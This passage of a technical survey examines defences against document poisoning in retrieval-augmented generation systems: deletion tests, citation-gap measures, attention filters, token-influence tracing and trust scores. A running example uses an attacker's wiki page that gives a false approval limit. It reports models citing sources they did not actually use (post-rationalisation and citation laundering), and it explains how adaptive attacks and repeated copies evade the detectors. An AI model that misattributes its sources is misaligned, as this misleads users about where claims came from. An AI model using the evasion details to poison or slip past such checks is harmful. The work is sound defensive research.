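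Mohanty and colleagues expected the reordering and voting layers to work as long as false documents made up less than half of the retrieved set. In their measurements, the limit was 21%, 25% or 56%, depending on the collection. The attack succeeded on 13% of questions when one of five documents was false, and on 42% when two were.

RobustRAG keeps its answers independent by having one model answer from each document separately, so a false document can change only one answer. If a panel of models reads all the documents together, a false document can change every answer. A company that can make five model calls would therefore learn more by giving one model five documents separately than by giving five models the same set. The documents may still not be independent, because one attacker may have written several of them.

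### Old versions and regional rules

The methods above assume that genuine documents agree. In a company they often don't, and these legitimate differences are likely to cause most false alarms. Last year's policy may give a lower limit than this year's. The German subsidiary may have its own limit in euros. A draft may contain a figure that nobody approved. One document may state an amount before tax and another after tax.

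An old version of a document does more damage than an occasional error by the entailment model. Shen and colleagues' proof assumes that false contradictions are rare and independent, with each pair of genuine documents having a small chance of one. An outdated policy contradicts every current document, so one old file can create several conflicts in the graph at once.

The majority can also be out of date. Suppose finance raised the limit from $15,000 to $20,000 last month:

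| Document | Limit |
|---|---|
| Current policy | $20,000 |
| Previous policy | $15,000 |
| Training slides | $15,000 |
| Manager's handbook | $15,000 |
| Attacker's wiki page | $60,000 |

The largest consistent set contains the three documents that give $15,000. The method would remove both the attacker's figure and the correct one, because each appears in only one document, which contradicts the rest. If the slides and the handbook copied $15,000 from the previous policy, counting origins instead of documents would reduce that figure's weight, but the three figures would then be tied.

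A majority rule therefore cannot distinguish a genuine update from a false one, and would reject the genuine one, at least until people revise the other documents. The attack by Zhao and colleagues exploits the same ambiguity by presenting the false answer as the newer one, so a rule that always prefers the newest document would accept the attacker's figure.

The published accuracy figures are of little use for predicting how many false alarms a company would see. ReliabilityRAG lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on clean Natural Questions, but most of those questions have one accepted answer. For a company, the false-positive rate depends mainly on how many questions have conflicting genuine documents. If genuine documents conflict for 80 answers in 1,000 and an attacker has manipulated two answers, a check that flags every conflict would raise up to 82 alarms,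 of which at most two would be real.

The checker can avoid many of these alarms by comparing only statements about the same item, region and period. It then wouldn't flag differences between German and American limits, or between the limits for 2025 and 2026. RAGShield's detector similarly matches each amount to the item it describes. The region and effective date should come from the company's records, because an attacker could otherwise avoid the comparison by giving the false figure a different date or region.

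Removing old versions from the search index would also reduce the number of conflicts. The company should keep the old versions in a separate archive that the checker can read, since an earlier approved version may be the only evidence that a policy was improperly edited.

If documents still conflict, Shen and colleagues suggest that a future system could detect several large consistent sets and either describe each view or ask the user a question. An employee could then see that the limit is different in Germany and say which country the purchase is for. For the limits in the table, the system should also show who approved each figure and when. Employees could use those details to tell the current policy from the wiki page, which they can't do by counting the documents on each side.

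## Testing which document the answer depended on

The checks described so far compare texts, either a claim with its cited document or several documents with one another. They can't show which document the model relied on for the claim. In variant B of the running example, the $60,000 figure comes from the attacker's wiki page, but the link leads to the purchasing policy. To find out where the figure came from, a checker has to change what the model reads and see whether the answer changes.

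### Citations that name a different document

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation: the cited document must be in the retrieved set, support the statement, and have causally affected the statement. A support check tests the second condition but not the third. A model may state from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite whichever passage mentions Berlin. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same answer and the same link whether or not the model used the passage.

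One paper tested for post-rationalisation by putting questions from Natural Questions to Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to give cited answers. A short phrase that had a citation in the answer was then added to a different document, and the question was asked again. The phrase was usually a name such as "Emperor penguin", so it added no relevant fact to the document. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time if that document was relevant but previously uncited. The rate was 55% if the first answer had cited the document for something else, and 12% if the document was a random one. The paper's headline figure for unfaithful citations is the 57%, which comes from one 2024 model and an experiment with no control.

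Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the planting probe with a control. They copied four consecutive words from a claim into a passage that the claim did not cite, and left the cited passage in place. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article on Ledger. After the planting, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

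The control is the same run without the planted words, which is the original input. Its citation rate is therefore zero for passages the first answer didn't cite and 100% for passages it already cited for another sentence. After planting, the model cited 79% to 90% of the already-cited passages somewhere in its answer. This is a decrease from the control rate, but without the control it would look like widespread post-rationalisation.

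The table shows how often a claim's citation moved to a retrieved passage that the claim had not cited. The last three models are search agents trained from the first by reinforcement learning, with rewards that depend mainly on whether the final answer is correct.

| Model | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Search-R1 | 12.8% | 13.4% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
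| ReSearch | 14.1% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| R-Search | 14.7% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 5.9% |

Rewarding correct answers did not make the citations more faithful. The only statistically significant difference was an increase for R-Search on RAGTruth. The study could reliably detect changes of about seven percentage points, so it may have missed smaller improvements. It also gave every model five fixed passages, whereas the agents had learned to search over several turns.

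Khan and Bhuyan summarise the results on the Wikipedia-based datasets as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. But the probe measures how easily a citation moves, not the share of ordinary citations that name the wrong document. In the Ledger case, the first citation may have been faithful. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages may be following its instructions when it cites one that now contains the words. Even so, the results show that a model can cite a passage just because it contains matching words, so a link is weak evidence of where a claim came from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) still describes the faithfulness of citations as an unverified assumption.

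### The deletion test

The planting probe is a way to study models. To check a particular answer, a company can use a deletion test, which repeats the question without one of the retrieved documents to see whether the answer changes. A full test of $k$ documents takes $k+1$ runs, one with all the documents and one for each document left out.

The simplest version compares the answers as text. If the limit changes from $60,000 to $20,000 when the wiki page is missing, the claim depended on the wiki page. The checker should compare the figures, not the answers' embeddings, and turn off random sampling where possible. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) could not turn off sampling for GPT-6.1 Sol, which switched between right and wrong answers on 3% of their control questions when given identical input.

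A finer version uses the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers. Guo (2026), in *CiteShade*, defines the influence of document $S_i$ as

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, S)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid Q, S \setminus \{S_i\})\big)$$

where $Q$ is the question, $S$ the retrieved set, and $p$ the model's probabilities for the words of the answer. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For a choice between a few alternatives, it is $\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities with and without the document. Guo adds up the divergence over the words of the answer and leaves out the citation markers.

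The following figures are invented for variant B:

| Documents the model receives | Probability of $60,000 | Probability of $20,000 | Influence of the missing document |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 90% | 10% | |
| Without D1, the contract | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| Without D2, the policy | 99% | 1% | 0.14 |
| Without D3, the wiki page | 1% | 99% | 3.82 |
| Without D4, the FAQ | 90% | 10% | 0 |

The influence of the wiki page is $0.9\ln\frac{0.90}{0.01} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.10}{0.99} \approx 3.82$. The policy has a little influence because it makes the model more likely to give the other figure.

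The causal citation gap compares the most influential document with the cited one, $S_b$:

$$\mathrm{gap} = \max_i \Delta_i - \Delta_b$$

In variant B, the answer cites the policy, so the gap is $3.82 - 0.14 = 3.68$. In variant A, it cites the wiki page, which is the most influential document, so the gap is zero. The checker flags an answer whose gap is above a threshold. Guo sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the gaps on clean answers, so the checker flags about 5% of clean answers.

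The table applies the test to the approval limit in every variant, assuming that the model behaves as the example describes.

| Answer | Document cited for the limit | Document whose removal changes the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | D2 | D2 | Passes |
| A: $60,000, citing the attacker's page | D3 | D3 | Passes |
| B: $60,000, citing the genuine policy | D2 | D3 | Flagged |
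| C: approval rule left out | None | D3, because the rule returns without it | Depends on the version |
| D: $60,000, citing the edited policy | D2 | D2 | Passes |

Variant A passes because the citation is faithful, so catching the false figure still takes the provenance or agreement check.

Variant C passes if the checker uses only the gap, because the gap is calculated from the words of the original answer, and none of them concern the approval limit. To catch the omission, the checker has to generate a new answer after each deletion and look for added information. When the wiki page is deleted, the new answer includes the $20,000 limit, which shows that the page caused the omission even though the original answer never cited it. Of the four checks, only this one can connect an omission to a particular document.

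The gap also has to be calculated separately for each claim. The contract may well be the most influential document for the answer as a whole, because removing it takes away the due date. The policy would then have a positive gap even in the correct answer, while the contract would have a gap of zero in variant B, which could hide the problem. Calculating separate gaps requires no extra runs, because each run gives the probabilities for every word in the answer.

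Guo also tried a version meant to need fewer runs, which removes only the top two documents in a quick word-overlap ranking, plus the cited document if it isn't one of them. With three documents per question, this avoided at most one run in four. It also lowered recall from 77% to 46% on one type of attack, so it was hardly worthwhile.

### What CiteShade measured

*CiteShade* studies citation laundering, as in variant B. Guo gave six open models, with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, 100 questions from each of two public datasets. Each question came with three sources. The attacker controlled one, and the other two still contained the evidence for the correct answer. On the reference model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the strongest attack raised the share of wrong answers matching the attacker's from 1% to 68% on the MultiModalQA dataset. The attack used ordinary-looking prose with no instructions to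 the model.

Getting the model to cite a particular trusted source was much harder. Only 13% of the answers both repeated the attacker's claim and cited the intended source. The table shows results for all six models on the same dataset.

| Model | Cites the intended source, no attack | Gives the attacker's answer | Also cites the intended source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% |
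| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 68% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 80% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 30% |

Guo concludes that the more a model tends to cite, the more vulnerable it is. The table supports this only for Qwen2-VL-2B, which rarely cites in the required format and so can't launder a citation. Among the other five models, Qwen3-8B cites often but has the lowest laundering rate, and Gemma-4-E4B has the highest despite citing less often.

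The 13% is the nominal laundering rate, which counts answers by their text alone. The causal rate, which counts only those in which the attacker's document also had the most influence, is 5%. In seven of the 13 laundered answers, the cited source had the most influence, and Guo treats those citations as honest. An employee would probably disagree, because the answer is still false and the cited document doesn't support it.

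The low causal rate may partly reflect the way Guo measures influence. The divergence counts every change in wording, so a genuine source that shapes the phrasing can outrank the one that supplied the false fact. Guo also used a narrower measure, which counts only how much less likely the attacker's answer becomes when a document is missing. By that measure, the attacker's document was the most influential in every successful attack examined, 20 for each of five other types of attack document. For one of those types, documents containing instructions, the broader measure ranked the attacker's document first in only 8 of 13 laundered answers. The two sets of answers aren't the same, but the difference in results is large. A checker could apply the narrower measure to the figure given in the answer, without knowing what the attacker wants.

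The detection results use the broader measure. With instruction-bearing documents, the deletion test flagged 77% of the laundered answers (10 of 13), with a reported false-positive rate of 6%. With ordinary-looking prose, it flagged 46% (6 of 13), with a false-positive rate of 15%. In the seven it missed, the cited source had the largest influence. For each flagged answer, Guo removed the most influential document and ran the question again. Laundering fell from 13% to 3% with instruction-bearing documents and to 7% with ordinary-looking prose, and the correct answer returned in about 40% of flagged cases.

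The two false-positive rates probably come from the attacked runs rather than from clean answers. They match 3 of 47 and 7 of 46, and 47 and 46 are the numbers of answers with citations in those runs. Some of the "false" alarms may therefore be for answers that the attacker changed but that cited a different source. The threshold should keep false alarms near 5% on clean answers from the reference model.

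Guo could not find a useful threshold for models that cite heavily. The 95th percentile of the clean gaps was 14.7 for Phi-4-mini and 101.8 for Qwen3-4B, compared with zero for the reference model. Thresholds that high caught no laundered answers, while a threshold of zero wrongly flagged 28% to 45% of answers. Guo attributes this to the models often citing a source other than the most influential one, even when nobody has interfered.

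The questions may be part of the problem, because they require facts from more than one source. If an answer needs two documents and cites the less influential one, the gap is positive even though the citation is reasonable. A checker could avoid this by testing whether the cited document has any influence on the claim, rather than whether it has the most. The size of the gaps also depends on the divergence, which has no upper limit. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure with an upper limit, which might make it easier to use the same threshold for different models.

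Guo also tested an adaptive attacker, who makes the answer depend on the genuine source as well as the false one. On the reference model, wrong answers fell from 68% to 59%, but laundering rose from 13% to 21%. The test caught a similar share of laundered answers (43%, compared with 46%), but because there were more of them, the share of all answers still laundered after the defence rose from 7% to 12%. These percentages come from 100 questions per run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

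### Whether a support check can catch laundering

Support checking seems able to detect laundering, although Guo argues that it can't close this gap because the checker reads only the cited source, and the sign of laundering isn't there. The cited source in a laundered answer contains no evidence for the claim. A support check tests for that absence, which is why it catches variant B.

Guo's own results support this. The table compares the two checks on the same two attacks.

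| Attack document | Laundered answers | Flagged by the deletion test | Rejected by the support check |
|---|---|---|---|
| With instructions | 13 | 10 | 12 |
| Ordinary-looking prose | 13 | 6 | 11 |

The support check caught more laundered answers in both cases, but it is unusable in this form, mainly because of false alarms. It rejected 29 of 49 clean answers with citations, a false-positive rate of 59%.

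Some of these false alarms look avoidable. Many came from sentences that only name a source, such as "this information is from S2", and contain no claim to check. Guo warns that skipping these sentences would let some laundered citations through. It is better to attach the citation to the claim it refers to and check that claim, as in the pairing step described earlier. Some rejections may also have been correct. The reference model answered only 46% of the clean questions correctly, so some of its citations probably didn't support what it wrote. The questions also combine facts from several sources, so a strict judge that reads one source at a time will reject claims that need two.

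Guo is right that a failed support check doesn't explain what happened, but the deletion test can identify the document the claim came from. It can also find unfaithful citations that pass the support check. Such a citation does little harm to the employee if the claim is true and the cited document is genuine.

### When several documents carry the claim

Deleting one document at a time works best when a single document is responsible for the answer. If the attacker has two pages that both give $60,000, removing either leaves the other, and the answer doesn't change. Every document then appears to have almost no influence, the gap is close to zero, and variant B passes the test.

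Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *TracLLM*, which presents a method for investigating answers already known to be wrong. They put five PoisonedRAG texts per question in the collection, gave Llama-3.1-8B the 50 texts retrieved for each question, and tried to identify the texts that led to the false answer. The table gives the share of the attacker's texts that each method found.

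| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each text in turn | 24% | 27% | 34% | 19–33 seconds |
| Use each text alone | 87% | 77% | 76% | About 2 seconds |
| Shapley values, estimated | 82% | 75% | 72% | 108–152 seconds |
| TracLLM | 89% | 80% | 79% | 96–144 seconds |

Using each text alone was more accurate than deletion and much faster, because the model reads one text at a time instead of 49. But it fails when a claim needs two documents. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One text says that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, so neither answers the question alone.

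Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle both situations by averaging a document's effect over all the combinations of other documents. Let $v$ be 1 if the model makes the claim from a given set of documents and 0 if it doesn't. For two documents, the value of the first is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of using the document alone, and the second is the effect of removing it from the pair.

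| Situation | Effect of removing one document | Effect of using one document alone | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either document is enough | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The claim needs both | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The exact calculation needs a run for every possible set of documents, which is 32 runs for five documents and 1,024 for ten. Wang and colleagues estimate the values from a sample and use a search that discards unpromising groups of texts early. Their method still takes one and a half to two and a half minutes per question, which is too slow to run before an employee sees the answer.

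For a company with five documents per question, running both simple tests is a reasonable compromise. It takes about twice as many runs as one test and covers both rows of the table. A company that already gets a separate answer from each document, as RobustRAG does, has half of these results. If the system answers $20,000 from the policy alone and $60,000 from each of two wiki pages alone, the policy wasn't the source of the $60,000.

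Genuine copies cause the same problem. If the policy and the training slides both give $20,000, removing the policy leaves the answer unchanged, and a checker might conclude that the model had not used it. Yuan and colleagues studied this in long documents, where a fact can appear in several places, such as a chart and the sentence that describes it. For 19.5% of the 154 questions in their sample, a required fact also appeared outside the location that the dataset listed as the evidence. In a larger pooled sample, the same was true for 14 of the 26 questions on financial reports, which are closer to company documents. A language model did most of the labelling, and a review by two people suggested that it had missed some copies.

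One study first hid the location listed for each answer, then hid every copy it had found. It tested three models that read page images, including GPT-6.1 Sol, and one text model, Qwen3-4B. Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the listed location was hidden, but not when all the known copies were. These answers depended on the document, but hiding one location didn't reveal that. The samples were small, with only 25 to 32 answers per model.

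The remedy is to delete all copies of a fact together. Yuan and colleagues had a model find the copies automatically. Hiding these copies lowered the share of answers that survived from 76–86% to 32–38%. When they hid every copy they had labeled, the share was 20–24%. A simpler rule, which hid every block of text containing the same key words or figures, lowered survival further, but it hid three times as much text and changed more answers that had no copies.

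When two documents state the same fact, group deletion still can't identify which one the model used, because removing one, the other or both gives the same results in either case. This matters little if both documents are genuine, but more if one is an attacker's page that repeats a true statement from the policy, even though the claim is then correct.

For manipulated answers, group deletion also overlaps with the support check. To test the $60,000 claim in variant B, the checker would remove every page that gives $60,000. The limit in the answer would then change to $20,000, showing that the claim came from those pages. The cited policy isn't one of them, but the checker had already found this when it searched for documents that give $60,000.

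### Attention as a cheaper signal

A language model's attention weights show how much it draws on each earlier word while writing. A checker can take them from the run that produced the answer, without deleting any text from the input. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses them to find malicious text in long inputs and reports better accuracy and speed than earlier tracing methods.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) presents the Attention-Variance Filter, or AV Filter, which uses attention to remove suspicious passages. The filter adds up the attention from the answer to each passage and expresses it as a percentage of the total. If one false passage has overridden nine genuine ones, it should have an unusually large share, so the filter calculates the variance of the percentages. If the variance is above a threshold, the filter removes the passage with the highest share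 and repeats the calculation. It stops when the variance is low enough or when it has removed the maximum number of passages that the attacker is assumed to control.

With ten passages at 10% each, the variance is 0. If one passage has 28% and the others have 8% each, the variance is

$$\frac{(28-10)^2 + 9\,(8-10)^2}{10} = 36$$

The researchers' threshold is 26.2, so the filter would remove the passage with 28%. They set it one standard deviation above the average for clean sets, which would flag about 16% of clean sets if the variances were normally distributed. They accept these false alarms because losing one genuine passage in ten rarely changes the answer.

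The table shows results on RealtimeQA, with one malicious passage among ten. For GPT-4o, whose attention weights aren't public, the filter used Mistral-7B's. Each cell gives the figure without the filter, then with it.

| Model | Correct answers, no attack | Attack success, instructions | Attack success, false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 72.0% / 64.0% | 26.6% / 2.4% | 23.4% / 8.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 61.0% / 56.0% | 88.2% / 5.0% | 17.2% / 6.6% |
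| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% / 67.0% | 14.0% / 2.8% | 29.4% / 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.0% / 57.0% | 49.6% / 10.3% | 17.0% / 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% / 63.0% | 33.4% / 7.0% | 26.6% / 9.2% |

The filter lowered the success rate of both types of attack on every model. Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold using clean questions from this dataset, but the filter also worked on Natural Questions in most cases. The main exception was DeepSeek's model, where injected instructions still succeeded at least 19% of the time.

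Attention is less impressive as a detector. Given a clean set of documents and an attacked set for the same question, the method picked the attacked one 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A company checking a live answer has only one set, which makes the task harder. The researchers also built adaptive attacks that spread the attention more evenly, and these succeeded up to 35% of the time. These attacks needed full access to the model and up to about three hours of computation per question.

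Choudhary and colleagues don't claim that attention measures causal influence. A passage can receive attention because the model is comparing it with another, or because it contains the only relevant fact. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also found that overlapping passages divide attention among themselves.

The filter assumes that at least two genuine passages support the correct answer, which is often untrue of company documents. When an employee asks about the invoice date, only the contract contains the answer. If the contract receives 55% of the attention and the other three documents 15% each, the variance is 300, and the filter removes the contract. For the approval limit, each figure appears in only one document, and the researchers say such a split can't be resolved without outside evidence.

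### Influential words that recur across documents

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for the attacker's answer instead of the attacker's document. Their method, TRACE, runs before the model answers. It measures how strongly each token in a document affects the probability that the model will begin a standard reply, $y$:

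$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_i) = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_{1:n}) \right\rVert_2$$

where $x_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i}$ shows how much the probability would change if those numbers changed slightly, so the method needs access to the model's internals.

TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each document, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. It keeps the phrases that recur in several documents. It then measures influence again with each phrase as the expected reply, and raises an alert if influential tokens again recur across documents. The recurring phrase is often the answer the attacker wanted.

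The researchers tested TRACE on six open models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, with five retrieved documents and five PoisonedRAG texts per question. Under the most sensitive settings, it detected more than 90% of attacked sets for nearly all the models. Under the strictest settings, it wrongly flagged 7.7% of clean sets on average. Because the settings differ, these two results can't be combined. With intermediate settings on three of the models, TRACE detected 88.1% of attacked sets and wrongly flagged 13.2% of clean ones. It took about one second per question on Llama-3.1-8B and nine seconds on Qwen-3.5-4B.

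TRACE can't distinguish a false consensus from a true one. When at least three genuine passages directly supported the correct answer, the false-positive rate rose to 39.2%, although this test had only 17 questions, each run on three models. The method also needs several malicious documents, and Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that use only one. The AV Filter is based on the opposite assumption, that the attacker controls a minority of the passages.

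In variant B, only the wiki page gives the false figure of $60,000, so TRACE would not find it recurring. If the policy, its PDF copy, the training slides and the manager's handbook all gave $20,000, TRACE could raise an alert about the correct limit.

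## How well the checks catch answers that are mostly true

In the running example, the attacker mostly relies on a false figure. An attacker can also soften a rule, add a statement that undermines it, omit it, or choose which true facts to include. These changes leave different traces, and some leave no trace in the answer itself.

### What each kind of change leaves behind

The last example supposes that an employee asks whether to renew a supplier's contract.

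| Change | Example | Trace | Check that could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name or figure | Finance approves purchases above $60,000 | A different value in any genuine document that survives | Support from trusted documents, agreement |
| Weakened qualifier | Purchases above $20,000 should normally go to finance | One or two words; every figure matches | Support check that compares how strict the rule is |
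| Added contradiction | The limit is $20,000, but it doesn't apply to existing suppliers | Two statements that can't both hold | Support from trusted documents, comparison of the answer's own claims |
| Omitted rule | Only the due date | None in the answer | Comparison of the answer with what trusted documents say |
| Slanted selection | Renew, because the supplier's prices and quality are good | None in any single claim | Comparison with the evidence on the other side |

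A swapped figure is easy to catch if a genuine copy of the source survives. If the source was edited in place, there may be no such copy, and Patil's measurements showed that changing an amount barely changes a passage's embedding. Weakening a qualifier leaves all the names and figures intact, so software that compares numbers will pass the answer, and a language model may accept it as a paraphrase. The model judging the answer has to decide whether the passage makes the rule optional or compulsory.

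A check that starts from the claims in the answer won't catch omissions or slanted selections, because the evidence of manipulation is in documents the answer doesn't mention.

### The Tampere evaluation agent

*Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested contradictions, swaps and subtle changes separately, along with injected instructions. Its Evaluation Agent, software developed at Tampere University in Finland, scores the retrieved documents and the answer together. All the attacks altered existing documents, so this is one of the few tests of in-place edits.

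The agent looks for five signs of manipulation in each document:

- wording typical of instructions or contradictions
- odd formatting, such as excessive capitals or repetition
- a conflict between the document's first and second halves, according to an entailment model
- a conflict with other retrieved documents
- an embedding far from the average of the retrieved set

It combines these into a probability $P_i$ that document $i$ is poisoned, then averages the probabilities, giving more weight to documents with a higher search score. The result, $P$, is one of three parts of the Trust Index:

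$$T = 0.40\,F + 0.35\,C + 0.25\,(1-P)$$

$F$ measures how strongly the documents imply the answer, and $C$ measures how consistent the documents are with one another. $F$, $C$ and $T$ all range from 0 to 1, and the agent flags a case if $T$ is below 0.5.

Since $P$ can lower the index by at most 0.25, a heavily contaminated set can still pass. Suppose $F = 0.8$, $C = 0.7$ and $P = 0.9$. Then $T = 0.32 + 0.245 + 0.025 = 0.59$, even though the agent is almost certain that the documents are poisoned. Giri and colleagues therefore multiply $T$ by a correction when $P$ is above 0.70:

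$$d(P) = 1 - 0.4\,\frac{P - 0.70}{0.30}$$

For $P = 0.9$ the correction is 0.733, so the index falls to 0.43 and the agent flags the case.

### What the agent caught

The main test used Llama 3.3 70B and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In each run, the researchers asked 50 questions using a clean document collection, then the same 50 using a collection in which they had altered 30% of the documents. Each run therefore had about 15 poisoned cases and 85 clean ones. A system that never flagged anything would be right about 85% of the time, so accuracy is not a very useful measure here.

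Giri and colleagues also built a secure-coding assistant with 40 rules based on public lists of software weaknesses. The table shows recall for both tests, with 95% confidence intervals for TruthfulQA. The counts of wrongly flagged clean cases are calculated from the published accuracy and precision, which also imply that each secure-coding run had 12 poisoned and 68 clean cases.

| Change | TruthfulQA: recall | TruthfulQA: wrongly flagged | Secure coding: recall | Secure coding: wrongly flagged |
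|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | 100% (80–100%) | 1 of 85 | 100% | 2 of 68 |
| Added contradiction | 53% (30–75%) | 1 of 85 | 0% | 0 of 68 |
| Subtle change | 20% (7–45%) | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0 of 68 |
| Entity swap | 0% (0–20%) | 0 of 85 | 58% | 17 of 68 |
| Mixture | 40% (20–64%) | 0 of 85 | 8% | 0 of 68 |

The perfect score for detecting instructions is probably optimistic. The agent has fixed rules for instruction phrases, and the researchers tested it on phrases from their own attack generator. An adaptive attacker would use different phrases.

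The agent could detect almost nothing wrong with swapped names and figures on TruthfulQA. The average $P$ was about 0.32, compared with 0.99 for instructions, so the correction had no effect. Giri and colleagues conclude that adjusting weights or thresholds would not fix this, because the agent would need outside knowledge of the true value. CiteShade's deletion test also had lower recall on ordinary-looking prose than on documents containing instructions.

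Recall for swaps was higher in secure coding, at 58%, which Giri and colleagues attribute to conflicts between the altered values and other rules. But the agent also flagged a quarter of the clean cases, and its accuracy of 72.5% was worse than if it had flagged nothing. Some of these false alarms may come from questions that retrieved an altered rule meant for a different question. In those cases, the agent is right that the documents are contaminated, but the answer may be fine.

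Contradictions fell from 53% to 0% between the two tests. The researchers wrote new versions of the attacks for secure coding, so the drop may be due to the new wording as much as the change of subject. With only 12 to 15 poisoned cases per run, one or two cases change these percentages considerably.

On FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking, the agent was right 73% of the time, again worse than if it had flagged nothing. Clean cases had an average Trust Index only 0.035 higher than poisoned ones, whereas the gap was 0.225 for the mixture on TruthfulQA. A company would therefore have to recalibrate the agent on its own documents, and even then the agent might not separate clean cases from poisoned ones.

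The index also depends on how the model writes. Qwen 3.5 35B often hedges, so its answers are harder for the entailment model to match with the documents. The agent wrongly flagged 21 to 23 of Qwen's 85 clean cases. After calibration, the best thresholds were 0.71 for Llama, 0.58 for Mistral 7B and 0.43 for Qwen, so replacing the model means setting the threshold again.

Giri and colleagues recalculated the results for the mixture with parts of the index removed:

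| Parts used | Poisoned cases caught, of 15 | Clean cases flagged, of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment only | 0 | 1 |
| Entailment and consistency | 2 | 3 |
| Full index, no correction | 2 | 0 |
| Full index with correction | 6 | 0 |
| Poison detector only | 8 | 2 |

Entailment alone caught nothing because, like a groundedness check, it passes any answer that an altered document implies. The poison detector accounted for most of the detections. Combining it with the other scores removed two false alarms but lost two detections, which may be worse for a company that worries more about missed attacks than false alarms.

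### The same score for a right and a wrong answer

The agent detects poisoned documents in the retrieved set. Giri and colleagues did not measure whether the model repeated the falsehood, and the formula can't reliably distinguish answers that repeat it from answers that don't.

Suppose an employee asks only about the approval limit, and the system retrieves both the policy, which says $20,000, and the attacker's wiki page, which says $60,000. Whichever figure the model gives, one of the documents implies it. The agent calculates $F$ from documents that imply the answer and doesn't count contradictions, because its entailment model gives unrelated text nearly the same contradiction score as text that contradicts the answer. $F$ might therefore be 0.95 for either answer. $C$ and $P$ depend only on the documents, so they are also the same for both. With $C = 0.6$ and $P = 0.4$, the Trust Index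 is $0.38 + 0.21 + 0.15 = 0.74$ for each answer, and both pass. If $P$ were high enough to trigger the correction, the agent could flag both, including the correct one.

The agent also has trouble with answers that draw on several documents, because it compares each document with the whole answer. In the running example, no document implies both the due date and the approval limit. If no comparison gives a clear result, the agent sets $F$ to 0.5, whether the limit is right or wrong.

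A single score for the whole answer can hide one false claim among several true ones, as can an average of claim scores. A single score also doesn't show where the error is. Checking each claim against trusted documents and giving each its own verdict avoids both problems, so the reviewer can see which statement to correct.

### How often models repeat false evidence

Experiments on health questions measure how false evidence affects the answer, which the Tampere test leaves out. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave models questions about whether a treatment works, each with one document. They used 27 questions on general health and 22 on COVID-19 from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations. The table shows how often the models answered correctly when the question was neutrally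 worded.

| Document supplied | General health, GPT-4.1 | General health, GPT-5 | COVID-19, GPT-4.1 | COVID-19, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful, found on the web | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Helpful, with facts inverted | 34.5% | 37.1% | 78.8% | 82.9% |
| Fabricated from scratch | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

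A language model made the inverted documents by reversing claims in helpful documents, so they are the closest to a mostly true source. They misled the models less than complete fabrications did, but on general health questions they still led to more wrong answers than right ones.

The models resisted false evidence better on COVID-19 than on general-health questions, perhaps because their training data included more material about it. Training doesn't cover facts such as a company's approval limit, so the general-health results are probably the better guide to enterprise systems, and even they may be optimistic.

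Adding helpful documents restored some of the lost accuracy. When the question's wording favoured the correct answer, GPT-4.1 was right 1.7% of the time with one fabricated document, and 39% or 45% of the time with a helpful document added, depending on which document came first. When eight of ten passages were helpful, it answered nearly every question correctly. When an ordinary reranker chose the passages for the general-health questions, about 94% of them were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 was right on only 13% of neutral questions. That collection held six adversarial documents for every helpful one, so the test is harsher than the conditions a company would normally face.

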